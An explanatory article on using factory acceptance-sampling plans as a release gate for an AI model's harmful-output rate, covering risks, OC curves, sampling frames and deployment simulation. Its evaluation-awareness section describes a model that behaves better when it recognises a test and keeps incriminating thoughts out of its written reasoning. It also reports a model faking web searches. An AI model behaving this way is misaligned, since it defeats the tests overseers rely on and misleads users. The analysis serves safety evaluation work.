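# Single-sampling acceptance plans as a release gate on an AI model's harmful-output rate

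## What an acceptance plan is and what it promises

Acceptance sampling is a method from factory quality control for deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods, called a lot, after inspecting only part of it. In the simplest version, the single-sampling plan, an inspector draws n items at random from the lot, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than c, the acceptance number. Otherwise, the inspector rejects the lot. The plan consists of just n and c. Choosing them so that good lots seldom fail and bad lots seldom pass requires statistics, but an inspector can carry out the plan without knowing any.

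The same rule could serve as a release gate for an AI language model. The items are then uses of the model, a defective item is a use in which the model produces something harmful, and accepting the lot means releasing the model. The harmful-output rate, p, is the probability that one use drawn from a stated population of uses contains a harmful output. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the certification of a language model as a statistical test of whether its failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. Whether the factory guarantee also holds for language models depends on its exact terms.

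### A lot of a thousand pieces

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked through an example that still serves. A factory ships parts in lots of 1,000. Its usual output is 1% defective. The buyer regards a lot with 5% defective as unsatisfactory, and will put up with a 10% chance of accepting such a lot by mistake. Their charts give n = 130 and c = 3. So the inspector pulls 130 pieces and tests each one. With three bad pieces or fewer the lot goes through, and with four or more it does not. (At that point their inspectors went through every remaining piece, so a failed lot was a cost and not necessarily a loss.)

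Chance can lead the inspector to pass a bad lot or fail a good one. A lot with 50 bad pieces in 1,000 should yield six or seven in a sample of 130, but it passes if the sample happens to contain three or fewer. The exact chance of this is about 9%, a little under what the buyer allowed. A lot with only ten bad pieces should yield one or two, but about 3% of the time it yields four or more and fails.

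Four terms describe what the plan does about this:

- The acceptable rate, p1, is a rate good enough that the lot should usually pass. Quality-control writers call it the AQL, for acceptable quality level or, in newer standards, acceptance quality limit.
- The rejectable rate, p2, is a rate bad enough that the lot should rarely pass. It goes by several names in the literature: RQL, LTPD (lot tolerance percent defective) and limiting quality.
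- The producer's risk, α, is the probability of rejecting a lot whose true rate is p1.
- The consumer's risk, β, is the probability of accepting a lot whose true rate is p2.

*Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% for α and 10% for β as the customary values. For a language model with an acceptable rate of 0.1% and a rejectable rate of 0.5%, these values give a plan with n = 1,336 and c = 3. Testers draw 1,336 uses, and the model passes if three or fewer contain a harmful output. The acceptance number is the same as the factory's because the rejectable rate is again five times the acceptable one. The sample is about ten times larger because the rates are ten times lower.

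The size of a sample matters far more than the share of the lot it makes up. The factory sampled 13% of its lot, while 1,336 is a tiny fraction of the billions of uses a popular model may have, but this difference matters little. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* compares a sample of 20, with no defectives allowed, drawn from a lot of 1,000 and from an infinitely large one. If 5% of the items are defective, the first lot passes with probability 0.355 and the second with probability 0.358.

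### The curve behind the two numbers

The two risks pin down only two points. The full description of a plan is its operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the true rate. A few points from the curves of the two plans:

| Defective pieces in the factory lot | Chance the lot passes | Harmful-output rate of the model | Chance the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
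| 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.05% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 97% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 2% | 74% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 3% | 44% | 0.3% | 43% |
| 5% | 9% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The ideal curve would be a step, where the plan would accept every model up to an agreed rate and reject every model above it. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that only inspecting every item produces that shape. Nobody can inspect every future use of a model before releasing it, so a real curve slopes. A model with a rate of 0.3%, three times the rate the developer and the public had agreed was acceptable, still passes 43% of the time, which neither risk figure shows.

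A larger sample makes the curve steeper, so the plan can distinguish defect rates that are closer together. In one example from the same chapter, with lots of 500, distinguishing 5% defective from 15% takes a sample of 51, while distinguishing 5% from 8% at the same two risks takes 226, nearly half the lot.

Setting c at zero guarantees very little by itself. A zero-acceptance plan can be good, but only if n is large enough. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes the habit of calling such plans strict to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. In its example, an inspector takes five pieces from each lot of 50 and allows no defectives, and the product is 4% defective on average. The plan rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective.

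A consumer's risk of 10% means that a model with the rejectable rate has a 10% chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as a 90% chance that a model that passes is fine. Dodge and Romig admitted that the buyer would rather have an assurance that only a small share of delivered lots are bad. They declined to offer it because that share depends on how many bad lots the producer submits, which the plan does not control. Suppose developers submit 100 models to the running plan, half with a rate of 0.1% and half with 0.5%. About 48 of the better models and 5 of the worse ones pass, so roughly one released model in eleven is bad. If 90 of the 100 have the worse rate, about 9 bad models pass alongside 9 or 10 good ones, so about half of the released models are bad, although the consumer's risk is still 10%.

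For the same reason, the count is a poor measurement to quote. Dodge and Romig (1941) used the number of defects to determine which action the inspector should take, and they stated explicitly in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* that they did not use it to estimate the quality of a lot.

### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859

Dodge and Romig worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and by their own account the idea of a consumer's risk dates from 1924. The idea spread through military use in World War II. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the testing of bullets as the original military use. Testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but without any testing, the army may discover the duds only in battle. According to *Statistical Quality Control*, Colonel H. H.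 Zornig, who was not a statistician, suggested the phrase "operating characteristic curve" at the Aberdeen Proving Ground just before the war.

In 1950, the military standard MIL-STD-105A combined Army tables, Navy tables and the work of a statistical group at Columbia University, according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*. Civilian bodies then took over the system. The American version, now ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, dates from 1971, and the international version, ISO 2859, dates from 1974. Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* dates the cancellation of the military standard to 1995, but the civilian versions are still in use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a third edition of the main part, ISO 2859-1, in January 2026.

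### Whom a plan protects

The 1929 method fixes the rejectable rate, p2, and the consumer's risk, then finds the plan that meets them with the least inspection. The later military tables start from the acceptable rate instead. A user looks up the AQL and the lot size and reads off a plan that will pass most lots of that quality, but the tables don't fix the chance of passing a bad lot. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last revision of MIL-STD-105, cautions that the AQL alone does not identify the chances of accepting or rejecting an individual lot, and refers the user to the OC curve.

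*Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan with n = 20 and c = 1 that passes lots with 2% defective 94% of the time. That should satisfy the producer, but the plan protects the buyer poorly because it has less than an even chance of stopping a lot with 8% defective. Lowering c to zero raises that chance above 80%, but the plan then rejects about a third of the lots with 2% defective, which few producers would tolerate.

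The AQL system deals with this over a series of lots. Under the military rules, a supplier moves to tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive lots are rejected. After five rejections under tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier fixes the cause. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) describes the mechanism as "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer, combined with an upper limit on the risk of accepting the occasional poor lot. The pressure works on a supplier who will submit more lots from the same process, but has no effect when there is only one lot.

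For isolated lots, the Department of Defense advised choosing a plan by its limiting quality and a stated consumer's risk. ISO (2020) covers such lots in a separate part of its standard, ISO 2859-2, with plans indexed by limiting quality and a consumer's risk usually below 10%. *Sampling Plans with Low Consumers' Risk* (1990) recommends the same approach for defects so severe that extra care is needed to keep them from reaching users. A model release looks like an isolated lot, and its harmful outputs are often severe enough to need that care. Although developers release one version after another, each differs from the last, so past passes are weak evidence about the next version. The public should therefore ask first about the rejectable rate and the consumer's risk.

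The running plan fixes both ends of the curve, which is a popular compromise. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, called this no acceptable solution unless the two risks depend on the lot size and the other parameters of the problem. The objection has some force for a model with a very large number of users, because the customary risks of 5% and 10% don't account for the fact that wrongly accepting such a model affects far more people than accepting a bad crate of parts.

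### A trap in the names

Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but quality control and AI safety use these terms in opposite ways. A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to overturn it. Rejecting the claim when it is true is a Type I error, and failing to reject it when it is false is a Type II error. Which mistake counts as Type I therefore depends on which claim is chosen as the null hypothesis.

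| | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The product is good | Rejecting a good lot (producer's risk) | Accepting a bad lot (consumer's risk) |
| Safety certification | The model is unsafe | Certifying an unsafe model (consumer's risk) | Withholding a safe model (producer's risk) |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* follows the first convention. Feng and colleagues follow the second. Their null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, so their cap on Type I error limits the chance of certifying an unreliable model. Both choices are reasonable, but if a developer announces a test with "Type I error held to 5%", readers can't tell from that phrase alone whether the test limits the chance of releasing an unreliable model or only the chance of holding back an acceptable one.

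The Greek letters add to the confusion. NIST uses α for the Type I error, meaning the producer's risk. Feng and colleagues use α for the tolerated failure rate, which corresponds to p2, and ζ for the cap on Type I error, which corresponds to β. "Producer's risk" and "consumer's risk" are clumsier terms, but they make clear who bears the loss.

### What the guarantee rests on

The two risk figures follow from probability theory once certain conditions hold. Dodge and Romig stated most of them openly.

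1. The testers draw units at random from the population they care about. In the Dodge and Romig paper of 1941 the picture is a bowl of well-mixed numbered chips, one for each piece in the lot. The population must also stay the same after the test, which is easy to arrange for parts in a warehouse. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) spells out the equivalent for a certificate on an AI judge that checks another model's answers. The answering model's weights (its learned parameters), its procedure for picking words, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts must all remain as they were at certification.
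2. The units are independent. Each has the same chance p of being harmful, whatever the others in the sample turned out to be.
3. The labels are correct. Dodge and Romig assumed an inspection that "never overlooks a defect". The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 has a clause on inspection errors.
4. There is one test, and the testers fixed n and c before they saw any results. Single sampling allows one sample before the decision, and ISO lists lots that come back after an earlier inspection among the cases for its separate standard on isolated lots.

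A count such as three harmful outputs in 1,336 doesn't show whether any of these four conditions has failed. All four are in doubt for a language model because some of its users will be trying to provoke harm, its answers to similar prompts may go wrong together, the people or models that grade its outputs make mistakes, and its developers can retrain it after a fail and test again.

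## Deciding what to sample and what counts as harmful

Before testers can draw 1,336 uses at random, they have to decide what counts as one use, what makes it harmful, which version of the model to test and where the prompts come from. A factory inspector seldom has to think about this, because the parts are separate objects and the lot is in the warehouse. With a language model, testers have to choose, and a different choice can change the measured rate by far more than the factor of five between the running plan's acceptable and rejectable rates.

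### Lots and processes

In Dodge and Romig's example, a definite number of the 1,000 pieces were already bad when the inspector arrived. If a lot of N pieces contains D defective ones, the chance of accepting it is

P(accept) = Σ C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n), with i running from 0 to c,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. It describes drawing without putting anything back, so each bad piece the inspector pulls out leaves one fewer in the lot. Quality-control writers call the resulting OC curve a Type A curve.

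A language model has no N and no D. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow, and the uses that matter most haven't happened yet. What the testers have is a process that produces a harmful output with probability p each time someone uses it. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* gives the binomial distribution as the appropriate model for this case, and the OC curve is then a Type B curve:

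P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to c.

With n = 1,336 and c = 3, this formula gives the running plan's OC curve.

In the factory example, the choice of formula makes a small difference. A lot with exactly 50 defective pieces in 1,000 passes 9.0% of the time, while a sample from a process that makes 5% defective pieces passes 10.6% of the time, slightly more than the buyer allowed. For a model the difference is negligible, so the distinction matters mainly for what p means. *Statistical Quality Control* calls the binomial curve "correct in principle" for a statistically controlled product, meaning one made by a steady process. For a language model, p depends on how likely each prompt is to arrive and how likely the model is to answer it harmfully, so p is steady only if both of those are steady.

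*Attribute Sampling Plans* recommends Type A curves for isolated lots and Type B curves, which use the binomial formula, for a continuing stream. Type B is the right choice for a model release, even though a release looks like an isolated lot, because it is a single decision about a process that will keep running.

### One response, one conversation or one agent run

A harmful-output rate can't be compared with a limit unless it's clear whether the rate counts responses or conversations. Suppose 0.05% of a model's responses are harmful, each conversation contains ten responses, and no conversation contains more than one harmful response. Then 0.5% of its conversations contain harm. The running plan passes this model 99.5% of the time if the testers sample responses and 10% of the time if they sample conversations. The gap between these pass rates shrinks if harmful responses cluster in the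 same conversations, and it disappears if every response in a harmful conversation is harmful.

A single response is the easiest unit to sample and grade. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) graded only the final response in each sampled exchange and reported rates per 100,000 responses. They sampled user messages uniformly, which gives long conversations more weight than short ones.

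Some harm doesn't show up in a single response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. With agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing, the final message may be the least informative part, because an agent can delete someone's data halfway through and then write a polite summary. OpenAI therefore grades the actions Astra takes in its agent tests as well as the final response.

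A sensible rule is to sample the smallest unit in which a grader could recognize the harm. A grader can recognize a slur from one response, but needs to see a conversation to recognize that a chatbot is encouraging someone to depend on it, and a whole agent run to recognize an unauthorized purchase. A model that answers single prompts, holds conversations and acts as an agent therefore needs more than one sampling plan.

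### What counts as harmful

*Statistical Quality Control* warns that "defective" is a technical term for a part that fails its specification. The textbook notes that such a part may be perfectly good for its intended use, because specifications often include a safety margin. This ambiguity has caused misunderstandings in product liability lawsuits.

The meaning of "harmful" also depends on who defines it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines an output as unsafe if OpenAI's policy disallows it. Anthropic's Usage Policy defines how people should and shouldn't use its Claude models. Published rates of harm are therefore mostly rates of policy violation, which can include outputs that hurt nobody and miss permitted outputs that hurt someone. Because the developer writes the specification that its own product has to meet, anyone relying on a published rate has reason to read the policy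 first.

The breadth of the definition can decide the result. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty and diligence, such as inventing the result of a search or asking for needless confirmation, and one category merely records that the model's reasoning mentions being in an evaluation. Adding up their figures for GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in March 2026, gives these results under the running plan, if no response falls into two categories:

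| What the testers count as harmful | GPT-5.4's rate in real traffic | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 categories | 1.4% | Under 0.1% |
| The 11 kinds of disallowed content | 0.31% | 40% |
| Extremism, violent wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors | 0.03% | 99.9% |

A single count gives an unnecessary clarifying question the same weight as help with an attack. The 0.1% limit in the last row is far too high for harms as grave as helping with an attack.

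Factory inspectors commonly sort defects into classes such as critical, major and minor, and use a separate plan for each. This works for a model too, provided there are few classes. With 20 plans, each with a producer's risk of 5%, a model exactly at the acceptable rate in every class would fail at least one plan 64% of the time, assuming independent results.

The definition of harmful also has to stay fixed from before the sample is drawn until the model is accepted or rejected. OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories between system cards, and it cautions that scores from different cards don't compare well because policies, graders and datasets change. The definition can also depend on the user. OpenAI applies stricter limits to sexual content and several other subjects for users it believes are under 18, so a grader may need to know the user's presumed age group before labeling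 an answer.

### Which version to test

What users call a model is usually a system that combines a trained network with a system prompt, and it may also include separate filters that check inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the larger models' internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer mid-generation.

OpenAI nonetheless runs its main content tests without these system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's underlying behavior meets its standard. However, its tests of Astra for users under 18 included the age-specific protections. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different products. A release gate is meant to control what users will receive, so by default it should test the system as it will ship, with the same prompt, filters and tools. Testing the bare model is usually more cautious, because filters remove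 harmful outputs, but it can miss harm that arises only once the model has tools. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the bare model is the product, since anyone who downloads it can leave out the filters.

The model's settings during sampling also matter. OpenAI ran all safety evaluations for the versions of GPT-5.6 released in August 2026 at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model thinks least before answering, because that setting captures the vast majority of usage. A pass is therefore evidence about most usage, but the sample doesn't cover someone who asks the model to think for ten minutes.

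### Where the prompts come from

The sampling frame is the source from which testers draw their inputs. For a language model, testers commonly use a fixed benchmark (a list of prompts written or collected once), prompts that have caused trouble before, or a random sample of recent real traffic.

On a fixed benchmark, 0.5% harmful means that one prompt in 200 on the list got a harmful answer. How far that rate applies to other prompts depends on who compiled the list and why. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI introduced harder tests because models already scored so well on its older standard ones that those tests could hardly measure further progress.

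Those harder tests, which OpenAI calls challenging prompts, come from real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. The company states that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 show how far apart the two are:

| Category | Harmful answers to challenging prompts | Harmful answers in real traffic |
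|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |

No single conversion factor connects the columns. The rate on challenging prompts is about 60 times the rate in real traffic for sexual content and over 1,200 times for graphic violence. Graphic violence has the higher rate on challenging prompts, but sexual content is eight times as common in real traffic. A harmful-output rate of 0.5% would therefore be excellent on challenging prompts, where GPT-5.4 did better in only two of nine categories. In real traffic, 0.5% for a single category would be more than four times the rate of GPT-5.4's most common kind of disallowed content.

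Challenging prompts come from the failures of earlier models, so a new model can look better simply by failing on different prompts. They are still useful for checking whether a model has improved on known weaknesses, and for testing severe cases that a random sample would almost never contain.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments and that we should ask, as a biologist would of any experiment, what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In one of her examples, a model finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols, which isn't direct evidence that it could help a user rescue a failed experiment. By the same reasoning, a rate on a benchmark supports a claim about the benchmark, so a plan meant to limit harm to the public needs to sample how the public uses the model.

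For the running plan, we might therefore define p as the probability that the system as shipped, answering a user message drawn at random from the past month's traffic, produces a response that breaks a rule in one named severity class. Leaving out any part of this definition lets two people test the same model and honestly report different rates.

### Answering old conversations with a new model

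An unreleased model has no traffic of its own, so Williams and colleagues test it on the previous model's, a method they call deployment simulation. They pick a user message at random from recent conversations and delete everything after it. The candidate model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders with fixed instructions label the known kinds. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

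The researchers tried this on four ChatGPT deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions in advance but revised them in April 2026, after the release and before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

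Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, predicted and realized rates had a correlation of r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good but easy to overrate, because the realized rates run from below 1 to above 300 per 100,000. A method that only sorted categories into rare and common would also correlate well, and r would still be 0.91 if every forecast were halved. The typical size of the error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

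The simulation also predicted well whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it got the direction right 12 times (92%), against 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concern extremism, where no model gave a harmful answer in the test, so it could not show a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

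The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, and the test did not support it (p = 0.66). Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, largely because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were already accurate predictions. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, simulation gave the better estimate in 8 of 11 categories. Since a release gate exists mainly to catch such changes, the method may still be useful for one, though the failed test is evidence that it is imprecise.

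The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been far closer. The researchers traced most of their large errors to the simulated environment, which generated responses slightly differently from the live product. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to differences between the old model's conversations and the new one's. They have since fixed the mismatch they consider the main cause.

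Even ordinary forecast errors can greatly change a model's chance of passing the running plan. In 8 of the 11 disallowed-content categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low. The forecasts add up to 0.22% and the real rates to 0.31%. A model at 0.22% passes the running plan about 66% of the time, and one at 0.31% only 40%. If a simulation understates the true rate by the median factor of 1.5, a model at the rejectable rate of 0.5% tests at 0.33%, and the consumer's risk rises from 10% to about 35%. Drawing more conversations doesn't help, because the error is in the sampling frame. Testers who rely on simulated traffic could allow for this error by setting the plan's rejectable rate below the rate they want to exclude.

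For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead simulated both the new model and its predecessor on the same old conversations and compared the results, so that faults in the pipeline would largely cancel. The comparison pointed to a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in bad responses on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. This is a good way to find out whether a model is worse than the last one, but a gate with a fixed limit needs the absolute rate, which the remaining error still affects. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, which is better than before. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the pipeline.

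Samples of real traffic are also incomplete, and the rates measured from them change over time. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the API, which other companies use to build products, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations. Within those, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain part of this. A rate measured in November is therefore only a rough guide to the rate in January, and the researchers suggest sampling from the most recent traffic available.

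Agents are harder to simulate because their actions can affect live systems, and an unreleased model can't be run on those systems to find out whether it would damage them. In a test on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools' replies to commands. A third model then tried to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool-simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

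Outside testers have no private traffic to draw from. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they ranked two models correctly 64% of the time. With errors that large, an outside body could use public data to catch a model many times over the limit. It couldn't reliably distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, so an independent gate at those rates needs access to the developer's traffic.

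### When the model recognizes a test

Random sampling assumes that an item behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. This is true of a fuse, but a language model may detect cues that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and then behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model produces harm in 0.5% of ordinary uses but in only 0.1% of uses it identifies as tests. If it recognizes every test prompt, it passes the running plan 95% of the time, although the stated consumer's risk is 10%. A larger sample would only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely.

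Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to measure how recognizable tests are. They compared its real conversations with traditional evaluations, which included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating or scheming.

| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model judges the exchange to be a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
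| The model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning dwells on graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The detector recognized most tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file named solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was usually trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

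Results from simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real traffic on all three measures. On the first, OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. This closeness is the strongest argument for drawing test prompts from real use. The argument holds even where forecasts of particular rates are mediocre, because a prompt that a real person wrote for a real purpose has few signs of a test to remove.

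None of these figures measures how much awareness changes a model's behavior. The researchers had monitors judge whether such reasoning influenced the model's actions, and the monitors found influence more often in traditional alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But that judgment depends on the model writing its reasoning down, as do the second and third measures in the table. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so a low count of stated suspicions is weaker evidence of low awareness in Astra than in Sol. This problem affects the detector less, because it can recognize a prompt that looks like a test whether or not the tested model comments on it.

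## Setting the two rates and the two risks

Once testers have decided what to sample, they need to choose p1, p2, α and β. The sample size and acceptance number can be calculated from these four values, but the values themselves depend on judgments about how much harm a given rate would do and how serious the consequences of a delayed release would be. The running plan's values (0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 10%) are only an example, and a developer who copied them would be making those judgments without noticing.

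### From a rate to a number of harmful outputs

The expected number of harmful outputs is the rate multiplied by the number of uses:

| Uses per day | Harmful outputs per day at 0.1% | Harmful outputs per day at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Daily counts of harmful answers are easier to judge than percentages, so it makes sense to choose the counts first and calculate the rates from them. Suppose a chatbot handles a million uses a day. Its developer would accept 1,000 insulting answers a day, but would hold the model back if it expected 5,000. Dividing by the volume gives p1 = 0.1% and p2 = 0.5%. For usable instructions for violence, the same developer might set the limit at five a day, which makes p2 0.0005%. A sample of 1,336 is too small to test that limit, because a model at 0.0005% and a model ten times worse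 would both almost always produce a sample with no such instructions.

Severity therefore enters through the limits, with a separate pair of rates for each class of harm.

The tolerable rate has to fall as the number of users grows if the total harm is what matters. This is the case when a single successful misuse could kill many people, or when a fixed number of staff have to deal with the consequences. If instead each use carries a small risk to the user and a benefit that outweighs it, the same rate remains acceptable, because ten times as many uses bring ten times as much of both.

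The acceptable rate also has to be achievable. GPT-5.4, for example, would fail the running plan more often than not if all its disallowed content counted. A developer may have good reasons to demand a lower rate, but a low producer's risk is of little use if no model it can build reaches p1.

### Why a single limit is not enough

Truett's (2013) guide for US military testers, *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, reduces the choice of rates to deciding what level of performance should pass and what level should fail. Truett complains that defense requirements often specify only one of these levels. If p1 and p2 are the same number, α and β add up to 100%, so lowering one risk raises the other.

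In Truett's example, a system may fail at most 10% of the time and the testers have 50 trials. Allowing one failure keeps the consumer's risk at 3.4%, but a system that fails 5% of the time then has a 28% chance of passing. Allowing two failures raises that chance to 54%.

A rule that a model's harmful-output rate must be below 0.5% would have the same defect. If a regulator enforced it with the running plan, a model at 0.4% would comply and still fail 78% of the time. A rule of "no more than 0.1%" is also ambiguous. If 0.1% is the acceptable rate, the rule fits the running plan, which often passes models well above 0.1%. If it is the rejectable rate, the acceptable rate, p1, must be below 0.1%. With p1 at 0.02%, the plan would need about 6,700 uses.

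Moving p1 and p2 further apart reduces the sample the test needs, which helps when the budget is small, but Truett warns that the limits themselves may then become unacceptable. Neither guarantee applies to a model whose harmful-output rate falls between p1 and p2, so p2 should be a rate at which the public needs the gate to stop a model, and p1 should not be so low that hardly any model can meet it.

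### Where 5% and 10% come from

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) note that the limits on the two risks are usually 5% or 10%. Truett recommends an α of 5%, and never more than 10%, with a β of 10% or less, but reports that military testers often accept 20% for either because of cost and other constraints. Dodge and Romig used 10% for the consumer's risk in 1929. These values are conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of releasing a harmful language model.

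With a fixed sample size, lowering one risk raises the other. For 1,336 uses and the same two rates, the options are:

| Harmful outputs allowed | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 1% | 20% |

Allowing two harmful outputs in the sample instead of three cuts the consumer's risk by about 6 percentage points and raises the producer's by about 10. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the stricter limit is worthwhile when releasing a bad model does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as delaying a good one. If only one candidate in five is bad, the ratio has to exceed about 6.7, because there are more good models to delay by mistake.

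The harm from a delay depends partly on what people use in the meantime. Suppose the current model has a harmful-output rate of 0.3%, it is used a million times a day, and either mistake takes 30 days to correct. Wrongly holding back a model with a 0.1% rate leads to 2,000 extra harmful outputs a day, or 60,000 in all. Wrongly releasing a model with a 0.5% rate also adds 60,000, so the two mistakes are equally bad if we count only harmful outputs. If the current model's rate is already 0.1%, the delay adds no harmful outputs, while the bad release adds 120,000.

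A delay also keeps users from whatever the new model does better, and it costs the developer revenue. How much the revenue should count is disputable, since many of the people harmed by a bad release get no share of it. The assumption of 30 days matters too, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly once it notices the problem but can't recall published weights. This is a strong reason to set a much lower consumer's risk for a model whose weights will be public.

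The cost of testing is a weak reason to keep the consumer's risk at 10%. Reducing it to 1%, with the two rates and the producer's risk unchanged, roughly doubles the sample, adding about 1,300 chatbot answers to grade. Doubling the sample would be expensive if each test destroyed a shell or took a day on a firing range, but grading the extra answers costs little by comparison, at least where the harm is easy to recognize.

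### The chance that a released model is bad

Even a well-chosen β is not the chance that an accepted model is bad, which also depends on how common bad candidates are. Suppose, unrealistically, that every candidate is at either p1 or p2, and let w be the share at p2. Bayes' rule then gives

share of accepted models that are bad = wβ / (wβ + (1 − w)(1 − α)).

If 20% of candidates are bad, the bad ones that pass make up 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of all candidates, and the good ones that pass make up 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Bad models are therefore 2 out of every 78 accepted, or about 2.6%. If 80% of candidates are bad, the same calculation gives 8 out of 27, or about 30%.

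Göb and colleagues point out that two international documents define "consumer's risk" differently. In ISO 3534-2, a vocabulary of statistical terms, it is the chance of accepting a product whose true quality is bad. In JCGM 106, a guide to conformity assessment from a joint committee of metrology organizations, it is the chance that a product is bad given the measurement that led to its acceptance. They call the ISO definition "operationally useless" during an inspection, because nobody knows the true rate at that point. But they consider it the right one for designing a plan, since a producer and a consumer can say in advance which rates matter to them.

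The JCGM version depends on the exact count, so a model that passes with no harmful outputs is in a different position from one that passes with three:

| Harmful outputs in 1,336 | Chance the model is at 0.5%, if 20% of candidates are | Chance the model is at 0.5%, if 80% of candidates are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 2 | 3% | 32% |
| 3 | 13% | 70% |
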